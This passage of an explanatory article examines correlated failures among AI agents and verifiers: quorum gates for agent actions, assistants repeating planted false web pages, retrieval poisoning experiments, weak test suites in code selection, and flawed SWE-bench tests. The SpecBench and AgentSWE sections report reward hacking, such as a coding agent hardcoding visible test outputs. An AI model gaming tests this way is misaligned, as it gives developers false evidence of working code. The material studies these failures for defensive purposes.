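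When a condition can change quickly, it is safest to check it as part of the action. In one of He and Yu's incidents, a problem that justified an action disappeared before the action ran. The gate allowed the action when the agents could choose whether to repeat the check, but blocked it when the database had to repeat the check as part of the same operation. For the replica, the system could stop accepting new queries, count the active ones and delete the replica only if there were none. This check would have found the three queries even if every reviewer had approved the deletion, as long as it counted them directly instead of reading the feed.

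### What unanimity costs

Requiring all three reviewers to approve makes unsafe approvals rarer but lets any one reviewer block a safe action. In the simulation, the share of safe actions rejected appears to rise from about 1% under majority rule to between 10% and 12%. That is about what we would expect if each reviewer rejects 4% of safe actions, since 1 − 0.96³ ≈ 11.5%.

Requiring unanimous approval is a poor tradeoff when reviewers share evidence, because they still approve nearly three quarters of the unsafe proposals whose evidence is corrupted. It works much better when reviewers use separate evidence, but the benefit depends on how common unsafe proposals are.

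Suppose there are 3,000 proposed deletions, 300 of them unsafe. Three separate sources are each wrong 1% of the time, and reviewers with sound evidence err 4% of the time. Requiring unanimity instead of a majority would then prevent about two wrong deletions and block about 300 more safe ones. That may be worthwhile if a wrong deletion cuts off customers and a delay only means paying for an unused replica a little longer. Unanimity would be harder to justify for an urgent repair.

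He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, set separate limits for the two kinds of error. One limit, e, is the largest number of reviewers expected to approve the same invalid change. The other, u, is the number whose approval of a valid change may be missing because they reject it, abstain or respond too late. If there are n reviewers, none of them malicious, the number of approvals required, m, has to satisfy

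e < m ≤ n − u

If there are five reviewers, one feed can mislead three of them, and one reviewer may fail to respond, the only suitable threshold is four approvals. The three misled reviewers could meet a lower threshold by themselves, and unanimity would let the missing reviewer block a valid change. If two reviewers may fail to respond, no threshold works, and the developer has to reduce either the number who can be misled together or the number who may not respond, for instance by moving a reviewer to another source.

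In an early test on 40 incidents with five models, the gate allowed no unsafe actions, compared with three when the agents debated and voted. But it also blocked all 19 necessary actions. Much of this blocking came from a design mistake. Agents had to submit a proof with their evidence, and the gate rejected 140 of the 284 proofs. Of those, 95 were valid, but the gate discarded them because the agents had voted to investigate further or wait.

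After correcting this, He and Yu tested the gate on new incidents. Without further readings, the agents carried out four of the nine necessary actions. When the system could take more readings before deciding, they carried out all nine, and the gate still allowed no unsafe actions in the 31 incidents where its assumptions held.

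## One false web page repeated by several assistants

Assistants from different companies share the public web, much as the reviewers in the deletion example shared one company's monitoring feed. If ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both repeat a claim from the same false page, someone who doubts one answer and checks it against the other may mistake the match for confirmation. A journalist and a medical researcher have each invented claims and published them to test whether assistants would repeat them.

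### A hot dog champion and an eye disease

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain put a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website and ranked himself first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to people who asked about it, as he describes in the Scientific American podcast interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

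The page credited him with eating 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event that doesn't exist. According to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*, Gemini and AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results, repeated his text almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, though it may only have been slower to find the page.

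When Gizmodo tried the question later, Google's overview answered that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT listed hypothetical champions. When asked for real information, it called Germain's title fake and linked to his page. But correcting one answer leaves other false pages in place. Germain had also invented a ranking of traffic police by their skill with hula hoops. The podcast's host searched for it during the interview, and Google's overview described two of the officers Germain had made up.

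In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team made up "bixonimania", a discoloration of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that they published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) about it. The name given for the preprints' lead author translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgments thank colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one of the preprints states that all of it is made up.

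Even so, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini explained its cause, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of the questions described discolored eyelids without naming the disease. Researchers also cited the invented disease as genuine research in a paper in the medical journal Cureus. The journal later retracted the paper, according to Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*.

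The server has since taken down both preprints. In 2026 Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* reported that the assistants' answers had varied a month earlier, with Perplexity describing bixonimania as an emerging disease and ChatGPT describing it as probably made up. In the outlet's own test, Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT all said that it was not a real disease.

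### From the question to the answer

Companies don't retrain a model within a day, so the assistants must have found the hot dog page by searching the web. Answering from a web search takes five steps, and several of those steps lead different agents to the same page.

1. The model turns the question into a search query. Agents given the same question tend to search for the same words, because the question supplies them.
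2. A search engine ranks the pages in its index. Agents that use one index get much the same list. Separate indexes don't help if the false page is in all of them, and on a subject that nobody else has written about, it is likely to come first in each.
3. The agent reads a few of the pages. Search tools often return about ten titles with short extracts, and the agent opens those that look useful. Agents with similar lists will often open the same ones.
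4. The model decides how far to trust what it has read. Different models may respond to the same signs of reliability, such as precise numbers or a professional format.
5. The model writes one answer. If someone publishes that answer, later searches can find it as a new page.

The last step also removes a check that readers used to make. In *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026), the search consultant Lily Ray says that people used to get a list of ten links they could compare, and now get a single answer. Germain adds that readers who see a link to a self-serving page can discount it, but few people now click on the links.

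Osmanovic Thunström's preprints suggest that a professional format matters. Mahmud Omar of Harvard Medical School, quoted by Qazinform, says that models are more likely to expand on false information when it looks like formal medical writing. However, *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper To Vima, dates Copilot's first answer to April 13, 2024, and according to Straight Arrow News the first preprint appeared on April 26. If both dates are right, the preprints' format can't explain that answer, and two blog posts were enough to produce it.

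Agents can also fail together when web pages copy one another. After Germain's success, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival ranking with herself in first place, but an assistant she tried still named Germain. Germain thinks this happened mainly because several pages had by then repeated his claim, including his own BBC article, which said it was false. If he is right, even a page that debunks a claim can help the claim rank.

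Companies use the same method for profit. Germain cites a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to questions about the best product in a category drew on a blog post by a company that had ranked itself first.

### One false article among 15,476

Researchers measure how much damage one false page does by planting false passages in a document collection they control, as in *PoisonedRAG* (2024), and comparing a model's answers with and without them. Tests on the live web can't measure this damage because nobody controls the other pages.

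In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four artificial webs with 15,476 articles on 77 sites. The articles are about invented organizations, studies and court cases, so a model can't answer questions about them from memory. The researchers also discarded any question that GPT-5 could answer without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions.

Six OpenAI models answered each question ten times with ordinary search results and ten times with one false article at the top of the first list of results. The article gave detailed false claims, such as statistics from a study that doesn't exist. The true articles were still in the results, and several independent ones supported each true claim. The models could search and read for up to 100 rounds.

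| | Correct, ordinary results | Correct, one false article |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The two smaller models failed almost every question in both conditions. People who used the same search tool on a sample of the questions scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. The sample was small and came from one of the four webs, but the scores show that a careful reader could find the right answers.

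The models hardly changed their behavior when the evidence conflicted. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question with ordinary results and 6.61 with the false article, and the models' stated confidence stayed high while their accuracy fell sharply. Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models treat first place in the results as a sign of reliability. They tested the article only in first place, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its rank from the effect of its convincing detail.

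A majority vote among GPT-5, o3 and o1 would not have solved the problem. With the false article present, the three models together gave about 43 correct answers per 100 questions (18.2 + 16.7 + 8.4). A correct majority requires at least two models to answer the same question correctly, so the three could have produced one on at most 21 or 22 questions in 100, even with the most favorable overlap. With ordinary results, the limit is 76.

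These accuracy figures don't measure whether two models that failed gave the same wrong answer. They probably often gave the same one, because the false article was the only difference between the two conditions and most of the extra errors presumably repeat its claims. All six models also come from one company, so the experiment didn't test whether models with different training would be misled by the same article.

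### Ten pages that cite one press release

In an experiment on repeated claims, *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's date of birth. Each table named a source, and the model had to choose between the two equally plausible values. When each table appeared once, most of the models favored government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

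The researchers then set one government table against a social media claim, which they presented in three ways. The table shows how far each change moved the models' preference on average, compared with a single table from a single user.

| Presentation of the social media claim | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |
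| One table that names two users | 6.2 |

Repeating one user's table had nearly 90% of the effect of adding a second user with their own table, while naming a second user without repeating the table had less than a fifth of that effect. The models responded mostly to the repeated text rather than the number of users. In both versions with two tables, all 13 models ended up preferring the social media claim. Models from different developers can therefore adopt the same poorly supported answer for the same reason.

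Telling the models to ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore their original preferences. Additional training worked better, and cut the bias of one small Gemma model by almost 80% when combined with a prompt about credibility. The models had to answer without reasoning step by step, and models that reason first might do better.

Suppose a company issues a press release with a wrong sales figure and ten news sites publish it. None of the sites measured the sales itself, so all ten repeat the company's error. An agent that reads three of them sees the same claim three times. This kind of repetition misled Schuster and colleagues' models.

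Search engines don't remove all such copies. Google's spam policies treat scraped and lightly reworded pages as abuse when they are meant to manipulate rankings, but the rule on hosting other people's content explicitly permits press-release services and newspapers that reprint articles from other newspapers. In May 2026, Ticong reported that the policies now mention attempts to manipulate AI answers, although Google says this only clarifies rules it already enforced. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* notes that Google may act against sites that break the policies. An ordinary press release breaks none of these rules, but Gizmodo reports that questions about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey produced answers taken directly from press releases that gave high rankings to the companies issuing them.

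To see what the copies do to a vote, let three agents each read three of the ten pages, with no page in common. Each agent accepts the figure that most of its pages give, and the agents then vote. Suppose 5% of such figures are wrong. If the pages were independent, and wrong pages always agreed with each other, the calculation would be:

- one agent wrong: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725;
- the vote wrong: 3 × 0.00725² × 0.99275 + 0.00725³ ≈ 0.00016, or about once in 6,400 questions.

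But every page copies the press release, so the vote is wrong whenever the release is, which is once in 20 questions. That is more than 300 times as often as if the pages' errors were independent. A developer who checked the agents' citations would find nine different addresses. Treating the pages as separate sources gives a structural cut of four, since two wrong pages must reach each of two agents, but the real cut is one because an error in the release makes every page wrong.

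Adding a little accurate information doesn't help the vote much. Suppose the release is wrong, two more pages give the correct figure from an independent source, and each agent reads three of the twelve pages at random.

| Correct pages the agent reads | Probability | Figure it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | Wrong |
| One | 40.9% | Wrong |
| Two | 4.5% | Correct |

A single agent is wrong 95.5% of the time, and the majority of three agents is wrong 99.4% of the time. Yet in 84% of cases at least one of the three has read pages that disagree. Investigating whenever any agent reports a conflict would therefore catch most of these errors, whereas voting on the final answers discards those reports. If the agents share a search index and all open the same three pages, either all of them see the conflict or none do, and the chance of catching it falls to 45.5%.

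### When there is no conflict to notice

That rule works only if models recognize a conflict and report it. According to Qazinform, OpenAI responded to the bixonimania story by saying that its current models give safer and more accurate health information, and Google said that the answers in question came from older models.

Shah and Ozgur's results support this only in part. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy with the false article present, but it still lost almost three quarters of its correct answers, while the weaker o3 lost about two thirds. The experiment included no model newer than GPT-5, and the prompt didn't tell the models to compare sources. A current model with better instructions may do much better, and the human scores show how much room there is to improve.

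The corrected answers about bixonimania are weaker evidence than they seem, because by the time Straight Arrow News asked its questions, several news outlets had exposed the hoax and the disease had its own Wikipedia page. An assistant that searched for the name would find reports that the disease was invented. ChatGPT's correction about the hot dogs likewise linked to Germain's follow-up posts. Repeating a published correction is easier than doubting a false claim that nobody has questioned yet, such as the one on the hula hoop page.

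In Shah and Ozgur's artificial webs, a model that kept reading could always find the truth. At least at first, no other page contradicted Germain's ranking. With the press release, checking more pages can lead an agent to report the wrong figure with greater confidence. If it follows the sensible rule of confirming each figure in two other places, it will find nine more pages that agree.

A careful model can still check for other warning signs, such as an author who gains from the claim, a contest that nobody else has recorded, or ten articles that all use the same sentences and credit the same company. If it finds such signs, it can attribute the figure to the company instead of stating it as a fact, or decline to answer. Schuster and colleagues found that most of their models seldom declined when they had the option, although the tables gave them no way to tell which value was right. Only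 the larger Qwen models and the largest Llama model put much weight on that option, averaging about 30% to 60% when the tables named no sources.

Removing duplicate documents before the agents read them would help, but Schuster and colleagues warn that this is much harder with real documents than in their experiment, where the copies were identical. A program that compares only wording would count a press release as a new source if a journalist had completely rewritten it without checking its figures. It would also discard a genuine confirmation if two reporters had each confirmed a figure but described it in nearly the same words.

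## A weak test suite that accepts wrong programs

An agent can check a program by running it and comparing the output with the right answer, which it can't do with a web page. Developers who have agents write code therefore often use tests to choose among the programs instead of taking a vote. A weak test suite can still accept a wrong program, even though enough attempts are almost sure to include a right one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, 100 attempts include at least one right program 63% of the time, and 500 do so 99% of the time.

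A program can pass its tests and still be wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes an example from HumanEval, a collection of 164 short Python problems. The task was to return the positive numbers in a list, but one model's function also cut off everything after the decimal point, so 2.5 would become 2. The function passed because the tests for that task used only whole numbers. Any number of attempts could contain the same mistake and pass.

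### What passing the tests is worth

Suppose an attempt is right with probability p. The tests accept a right program with probability s and a wrong one with probability f. An attempt can then end in three ways:

- right and accepted, with probability ps;
- wrong and accepted (a false accept), with probability (1 − p)f;
- rejected, in all other cases.

The developer discards rejected programs, so the probability that an accepted program is right is

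P(right, given accepted) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but the one that passes is no more likely to be right.

Take tests that accept every right program (s = 1) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05). The result depends heavily on how good the model is:

- for p = 0.2, it is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.833;
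- for p = 0.01, it is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.168.

With the same tests, the developer ends up with a correct program about five times in six when the model is stronger and one time in six when it is weak. The weak model writes so many wrong programs that even the small share the tests accept outnumbers the correct ones.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a formula for any number of attempts. If q = ps + (1 − p)f is the probability that an attempt passes, then N attempts give the developer a right program with probability

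(ps / q) × (1 − (1 − q)ᴺ)

The proof uses the fact that picking at random among the accepted programs is the same as putting all the attempts in random order and taking the first one that passes. The attempts after that one therefore make no difference.

| Attempts | p = 0.2: at least one is right | p = 0.2: selected program is right | p = 0.01: at least one is right | p = 0.01: selected program is right |
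|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 89% | 78% | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 83% | 63% | 17% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 83% | nearly 100% | 17% |

In the bottom row, the weak model has almost certainly written a correct program, yet the developer ends up with a wrong one 83% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, the tests would have to accept at most about one in 890 wrong programs.

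False rejects do less damage as long as some correct programs pass. If the tests rejected half of the correct programs, the limit for p = 0.2 would fall only from 83% to 71%. If they rejected all of them, as audits have found for some benchmark tasks, every accepted program would be wrong.

The formula applies to one task at a time, and test suites vary. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs for problems from CodeContests, a collection of programming-contest problems, and found that the public tests accepted no wrong programs on most tasks but many on a few. Suppose f is 0.5 on a tenth of the tasks and zero on the rest, for an average of 0.05. With p = 0.2 and many attempts, the developer gets a right program on 93% of tasks, up from 83%. But all the failures fall on the tasks with weak tests, where two in three accepted programs are wrong. Having a second model attempt those tasks doesn't remove the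 weakness, because the same tests check its programs.

### Weaker models cannot catch up

Stroebl and colleagues were the first to study this limit systematically. They used HumanEval's own tests to select programs, then ran the accepted ones through HumanEval+, which has many more tests for the same problems. They did the same with MBPP, another collection of simple Python tasks. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

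Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For several of these models, an accepted program was less likely to be right than a single unselected attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study. No number of attempts can close that gap. The tests were weak on many tasks. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were right.

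HumanEval+ can fail a program for behavior the task didn't specify, because some of its tasks don't say what to do in unusual cases. One program failed because it reported an error for an empty list when the tests expected an empty list back. Stroebl and colleagues also dropped 28 MBPP tasks on which every accepted program from every model failed the stricter tests. The main cause was a bug in how those tests compared large numbers. If they had kept these tasks, the bug would have looked like a weakness shared by all the models.

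Iyengar confirmed the limit but also found that wrong programs pass HumanEval's tests more often when stronger models write them. The rate rises from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Both results can be true, though they seem to conflict, because Iyengar's figure is f, the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues' finding concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong.

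Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90% of the time, and that f, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, is 0.03 for the weak model and 0.31 for the strong one. An accepted program is then right 79% of the time for the weak model and 97% for the strong one. The strong model's accepted programs are more reliable, even though a larger share of its wrong programs pass, because it writes so few wrong ones. Its mistakes are probably subtler, affecting only rare inputs that a short test suite misses. A developer who replaces the model therefore has to measure f again, even if the tests haven't changed.

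### Why later attempts are worse

Stroebl and colleagues found that the more attempts a model needs before a program passes the tests, the more likely that program is to be wrong, even though each attempt is independent of the earlier ones. This happens because the model solves easy tasks within a few attempts, so the tasks that remain are mostly hard ones, for which it writes few correct programs. The same variation in difficulty made separately written programs fail on the same inputs.

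Their mathematical model shows how quickly this happens. With values based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. An attempt is correct 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. The first attempt therefore passes on 90% of easy tasks but only 35% of hard ones, which leaves few easy tasks for the second attempt.

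| Attempt | Easy tasks, as a share of those left | Tasks on which this attempt passes, out of all tasks | Wrong programs, as a share of those passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 66.9% | 16% |
| 2 | 17% | 14.6% | 42% |
| 3 | 3% | 6.7% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 4.1% | 62% |

Whether a third attempt is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does. The third attempt produces a correct program for 2.8% of all tasks and a wrong program that the tests accept for 3.9%. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts, even if computing is free. If the harm is more than about five times the good, even the first attempt isn't worth accepting.

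Stroebl and colleagues also measured this directly, using 200 programs per task in 1,000 random orders. They gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong program that was accepted a penalty between 0 and 8. At a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. At low penalties, the best number varied more. The share of wrong programs rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

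How heavily to count a wrong program depends on what the program is for. A wrong program in a prototype may waste an hour, but one in a payment system may lose money for months before anyone notices. Stroebl and colleagues don't estimate that weight for real projects.

### Measuring the tests before buying attempts

Iyengar turns the formula into a planning method called SPLIT. The developer first runs a pilot in which each model makes a few dozen attempts at tasks whose results the developer can check reliably. The pilot shows how often the models are right, how often the verifier is wrong and how strongly the models' failures overlap. SPLIT then calculates which models to use, how many attempts to make and how much to spend on checking.

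In the test with CodeContests, Iyengar calibrated SPLIT on half of the tasks, with 32 attempts each, and had it plan for the other half. On average, its plans fell short of the best plan in hindsight by 0.62 percentage points. Treating errors as independent increased the shortfall to 1.46 points. Always using the strongest model fell short by 0.94 points, and the difference between that rule and SPLIT could be due to chance. On this evidence, a developer with real tests and one clearly superior model may not need SPLIT.

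The planning matters more when verifiers reject correct programs. Iyengar also examined agents that repair faults in existing software, with a language model judging each repair. When agents had one attempt, keeping the repair only if the judge was at least 50% confident lowered the share of faults repaired from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected good repairs and there were no other attempts to replace them. With four or more attempts, a strict judge worked better.

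Asking more judges doesn't always help. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by s gives p / (p + (1 − p)f/s), so an accepted answer becomes more reliable only if f/s falls. On a set of mathematics problems, a majority of nine calls to language-model judges accepted 95.5% of right answers, up from 93.1% with one call. But it also accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, up from 50.7%, so f/s rose slightly. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote accepts them too. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the same change raised the share of right answers by up to 4.8 percentage points.

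### Agents that can see the tests

The calculation so far assumes that agents write each attempt without seeing the tests, but coding agents usually run the tests, read the failures and revise the program until it passes. In the extreme case, every attempt ends up passing, whether it is right or wrong. Then s and f are both 1, and the formula reduces to p. With p = 0.2, an accepted program is right 20% of the time instead of 83%. Seeing the tests may help the agent write a better program, but p would have to rise from 0.2 to 0.83 for accepted programs to be right as often as before.

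*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents one set of tests and kept another hidden. The benchmark has 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. The specification also requires these combinations to work, and each task has a reference program that passes both sets of tests.

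Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used. With Claude Code, the pass rate on hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower than on visible ones. The gap was smaller for stronger models and larger for bigger programs. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000.

One run shows how selecting programs by test score can favor the worse one. The task was to write a C compiler, and a search program kept whichever version scored highest on the visible tests. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table that matched the visible test programs to stored outputs. The search kept the table because it passed 97% of the visible tests, although it passed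 none of the hidden ones.

Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, agents wrote a separate piece of code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns from a joined table.

Visible tests can make wrong programs more alike. Agents that work without tests make different mistakes in different places. If they all see the same tests, they fix the mistakes those tests reveal, and the remaining mistakes are in the untested parts. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare the programs with one another, but failures to combine features recurred across agents and models. *AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents built or improved other agents, gives a more direct example. Two DeepSeek models independently used the same shortcut, recognizing the visible kinds of task by keywords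 and looking up prepared instructions for each. Their scores rose by 8.1 and 59.4 points on visible cases and fell by about 15 points each on hidden ones.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that an agent raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. Part of the gap may be due to inability, since combining features is harder than implementing them separately. When the researchers added tests of feature combinations to the visible set, the gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent had mainly lacked information on that task. The gap hardly changed on several other tasks, and it grew by 25 points for the C compiler.

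Hiding all the tests also causes problems. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), showing agents the full test suite raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 40.2% to 59.4%, though the agent was scored on the same tests it had seen. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 scored 4 to 5 points higher when they could see the tests for earlier requests but not those for the new feature. The visible tests protected existing behavior and revealed details such as function names. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents that could run the tests put the tested behavior into a throwaway demonstration and left the requested software library unused or missing, while agents without the tests built too little of the library.

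A developer can get some of both benefits by showing agents part of the test suite and using the rest to select among their programs. The tests used for selection have to stay hidden. If the developer tells agents which of those tests failed and asks for another attempt, the agents can start fitting their programs to those tests as well.

### Adding tests

More tests help if they reject wrong programs that the old tests accepted. The table shows the effect on the example, assuming the tests accept every correct program.

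| Wrong programs accepted (f) | Accepted program is right, p = 0.2 | Accepted program is right, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 17% |
| 1% | 96% | 50% |
| 0.24% | 99% | 81% |

The last row assumes that new tests catch 95.2% of the wrong programs that the old ones let through. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) reports that rate for tests written by a coding agent, compared with 80.9% for the strongest earlier method of generating tests. The study used 41 recent problems from the contest site Codeforces, for which 596 of 1,964 attempts by language models had compiled and passed the published sample tests. The official hidden tests weren't available, so the study could only compare the new suites with one another and may not have counted faults that all of them missed.

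Software projects are harder to test than contest problems, which have precise rules for inputs and outputs. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's repairs for faults in real software passed automatically generated tests, but 50 of those repairs (22%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that only about 40–50% of generated tests were usable.

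A generated test may be based on the same misunderstanding as the program it checks. If an agent wrongly assumes that a function should return whole numbers, it may write a test that requires 2 when the right answer is 2.5. The wrong program then passes the test, while any program that gets this case right fails.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured one way this happens. They collected faulty programs written by language models for three sets of Python tasks and kept only those that failed no more than half of the reference tests. If a task had several such programs, they chose the one hardest to catch. Five models then wrote tests under different conditions. A fault counted as detected only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct reference program, so a test with a wrong expected output did not count.

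A model detected about 14% of the faults when it wrote tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, and 25% when it started a new conversation and saw only the task description. Adding the code to the description lowered detection for every model, and asking the model to reason step by step or check its own tests didn't restore detection.

Neither the number of tests nor how much of the program they ran explains the difference. With an extra checking step, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests after seeing the code and 4,374 from the description alone, yet the larger set detected fewer faults. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the tests written after seeing the code had worse expected outputs, but they didn't check this directly. If so, the model had based those outputs on the faulty code.

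Writing tests first is therefore an easy improvement, but these tests still missed three quarters of the faults. If they were the only check and accepted every correct program, an accepted program would be correct 25% of the time for p = 0.2. Ordinary faults should be easier to find than the ones in this study. But a new conversation removes only the code's influence on the tests. If the task description is ambiguous, a model can misread it in the same way when it writes the tests.

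### Programs that check one another

A developer can test two programs without writing expected outputs by running both on the same input and comparing the results. If the outputs differ and the task has only one right answer, at least one program is wrong. Inputs that reveal a difference are hard to find, because most wrong programs give the same outputs as right ones on ordinary inputs.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, trained an agent to look for inputs on which two programs differ. (They are not the Ma and Zhang who estimated common-cause failures of pumps.) The agent receives a problem and two candidate programs, runs the programs to study how they behave, and writes a small program that generates an input. In training, it earned 1 point for a valid input on which the candidates differed, earned 0 for a valid input on which they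 agreed, and lost 1 point for an invalid input.

Selection then works as follows:

1. A model writes 64 candidate programs for a problem.
2. The agent examines random pairs of candidates and produces 512 inputs.
3. Every candidate runs on every input.
4. On each input, the candidates that give the most common output receive one vote.
5. The candidate with the most votes in total wins.

The table gives the percentage of contest problems solved in each of five sets. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters wrote the candidate programs.

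| How the program is chosen from 64 | USACO | LiveCodeBench | OJBench | ICPC-Eval | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 62.8 | 66.2 | 28.9 | 16.6 | 33.2 |
| By a model that grades programs | 61.9 | 68.0 | 29.3 | 13.6 | 32.8 |
| By generated tests with expected outputs (CodeT) | 69.8 | 70.5 | 32.1 | 21.3 | 40.1 |
| By agreement on random inputs | 70.2 | 70.4 | 34.1 | 22.2 | 40.1 |
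| By agreement on the agent's inputs | 74.5 | 73.7 | 34.9 | 25.8 | 46.4 |

The agent's inputs gave the best result on all five sets, though on OJBench the advantage over random inputs was less than one point. The grading model did worse than a random choice on three sets. On ICPC-Eval, its score fell from 18.1% when it chose from 8 programs to 13.6% when it chose from 64, perhaps because a larger group is more likely to include a convincing wrong program. With the agent's inputs, the score on the same problems rose from 23.1% to 25.8%.

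The method also found wrong programs that the benchmarks' own tests had accepted. In one problem, the goal is to get the highest total score by repeatedly removing two neighboring numbers from a list, scoring the difference between them each time. For the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, one accepted program returned 159 and another returned 167. The second program didn't require the numbers to be neighbors when they were removed, but none of the official tests had revealed this.

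Choosing a program by agreement is a vote, so a correct program loses if most candidates misread the problem in the same way. In Iyengar's study, Llama 3 8B produced at least one right answer in 10,000 attempts for 98% of 128 mathematics problems, but the most common answer was right for only about 43%. A perfect verifier would have found the rare right answers that the vote discarded.

When two accepted programs give different outputs for the same input, working out the right output is more useful than taking a vote, because the developer can add that input and output to the test suite and check every later attempt against them. Working out one output also takes much less work than reviewing 64 programs. If all the programs share the mistake, however, no input will separate them, and the developer needs a test written by someone who hasn't seen the programs and has understood the task correctly.

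## A benchmark whose tests reject correct programs

A test suite can also reject correct programs. If it rejects every correct program, a task the agents have solved looks too hard for them. Audits in 2026 found many such tests in SWE-bench, a widely used family of benchmarks for coding agents.

### From a bug report to a graded task

GitHub is a website where programmers share and discuss code. Users report a bug there by opening an issue, and a programmer fixes it by submitting a pull request, which contains the changed code and usually some new tests. SWE-bench, which dates from 2023, turns issues that programmers have already fixed into tasks for agents. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the procedure:

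1. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix.
2. It changes the code without seeing the tests.
3. The test harness, the program that runs the tests and records the results, runs the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it.
4. It also runs tests that passed both before and after, to check that the agent hasn't broken anything else.
5. The attempt succeeds only if every test passes.

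The people who wrote these tests were checking one particular fix, so they could use any name or message in it. SWE-bench runs the same tests on fixes by agents that have not seen the original.

One task comes from Pylint, which checks Python code and includes a tool for drawing diagrams of it. The issue is a request for the diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this put part of the solution in a new function, `get_annotation`, whose name does not appear in the issue. The new test file starts by importing that function.

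Suppose an agent solves the problem with a function called `read_type_hint` and produces correct diagrams. The test file imports `get_annotation`, which the agent's code doesn't define, so Python stops with an import error when the harness loads the file. None of the tests in the file can run, including those for unrelated features, and the attempt fails.

More attempts help only if an agent might guess the name. If an agent writes a correct fix with probability 0.9 and independently picks the hidden name with probability g, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes is

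1 − (1 − 0.9g)ᵏ

This is zero for any k when g = 0, but reaches 60% after 100 attempts when g = 0.01, although about 90 of the 100 programs are correct. The developer would then keep one program because of a name used in it and throw away the other correct ones.

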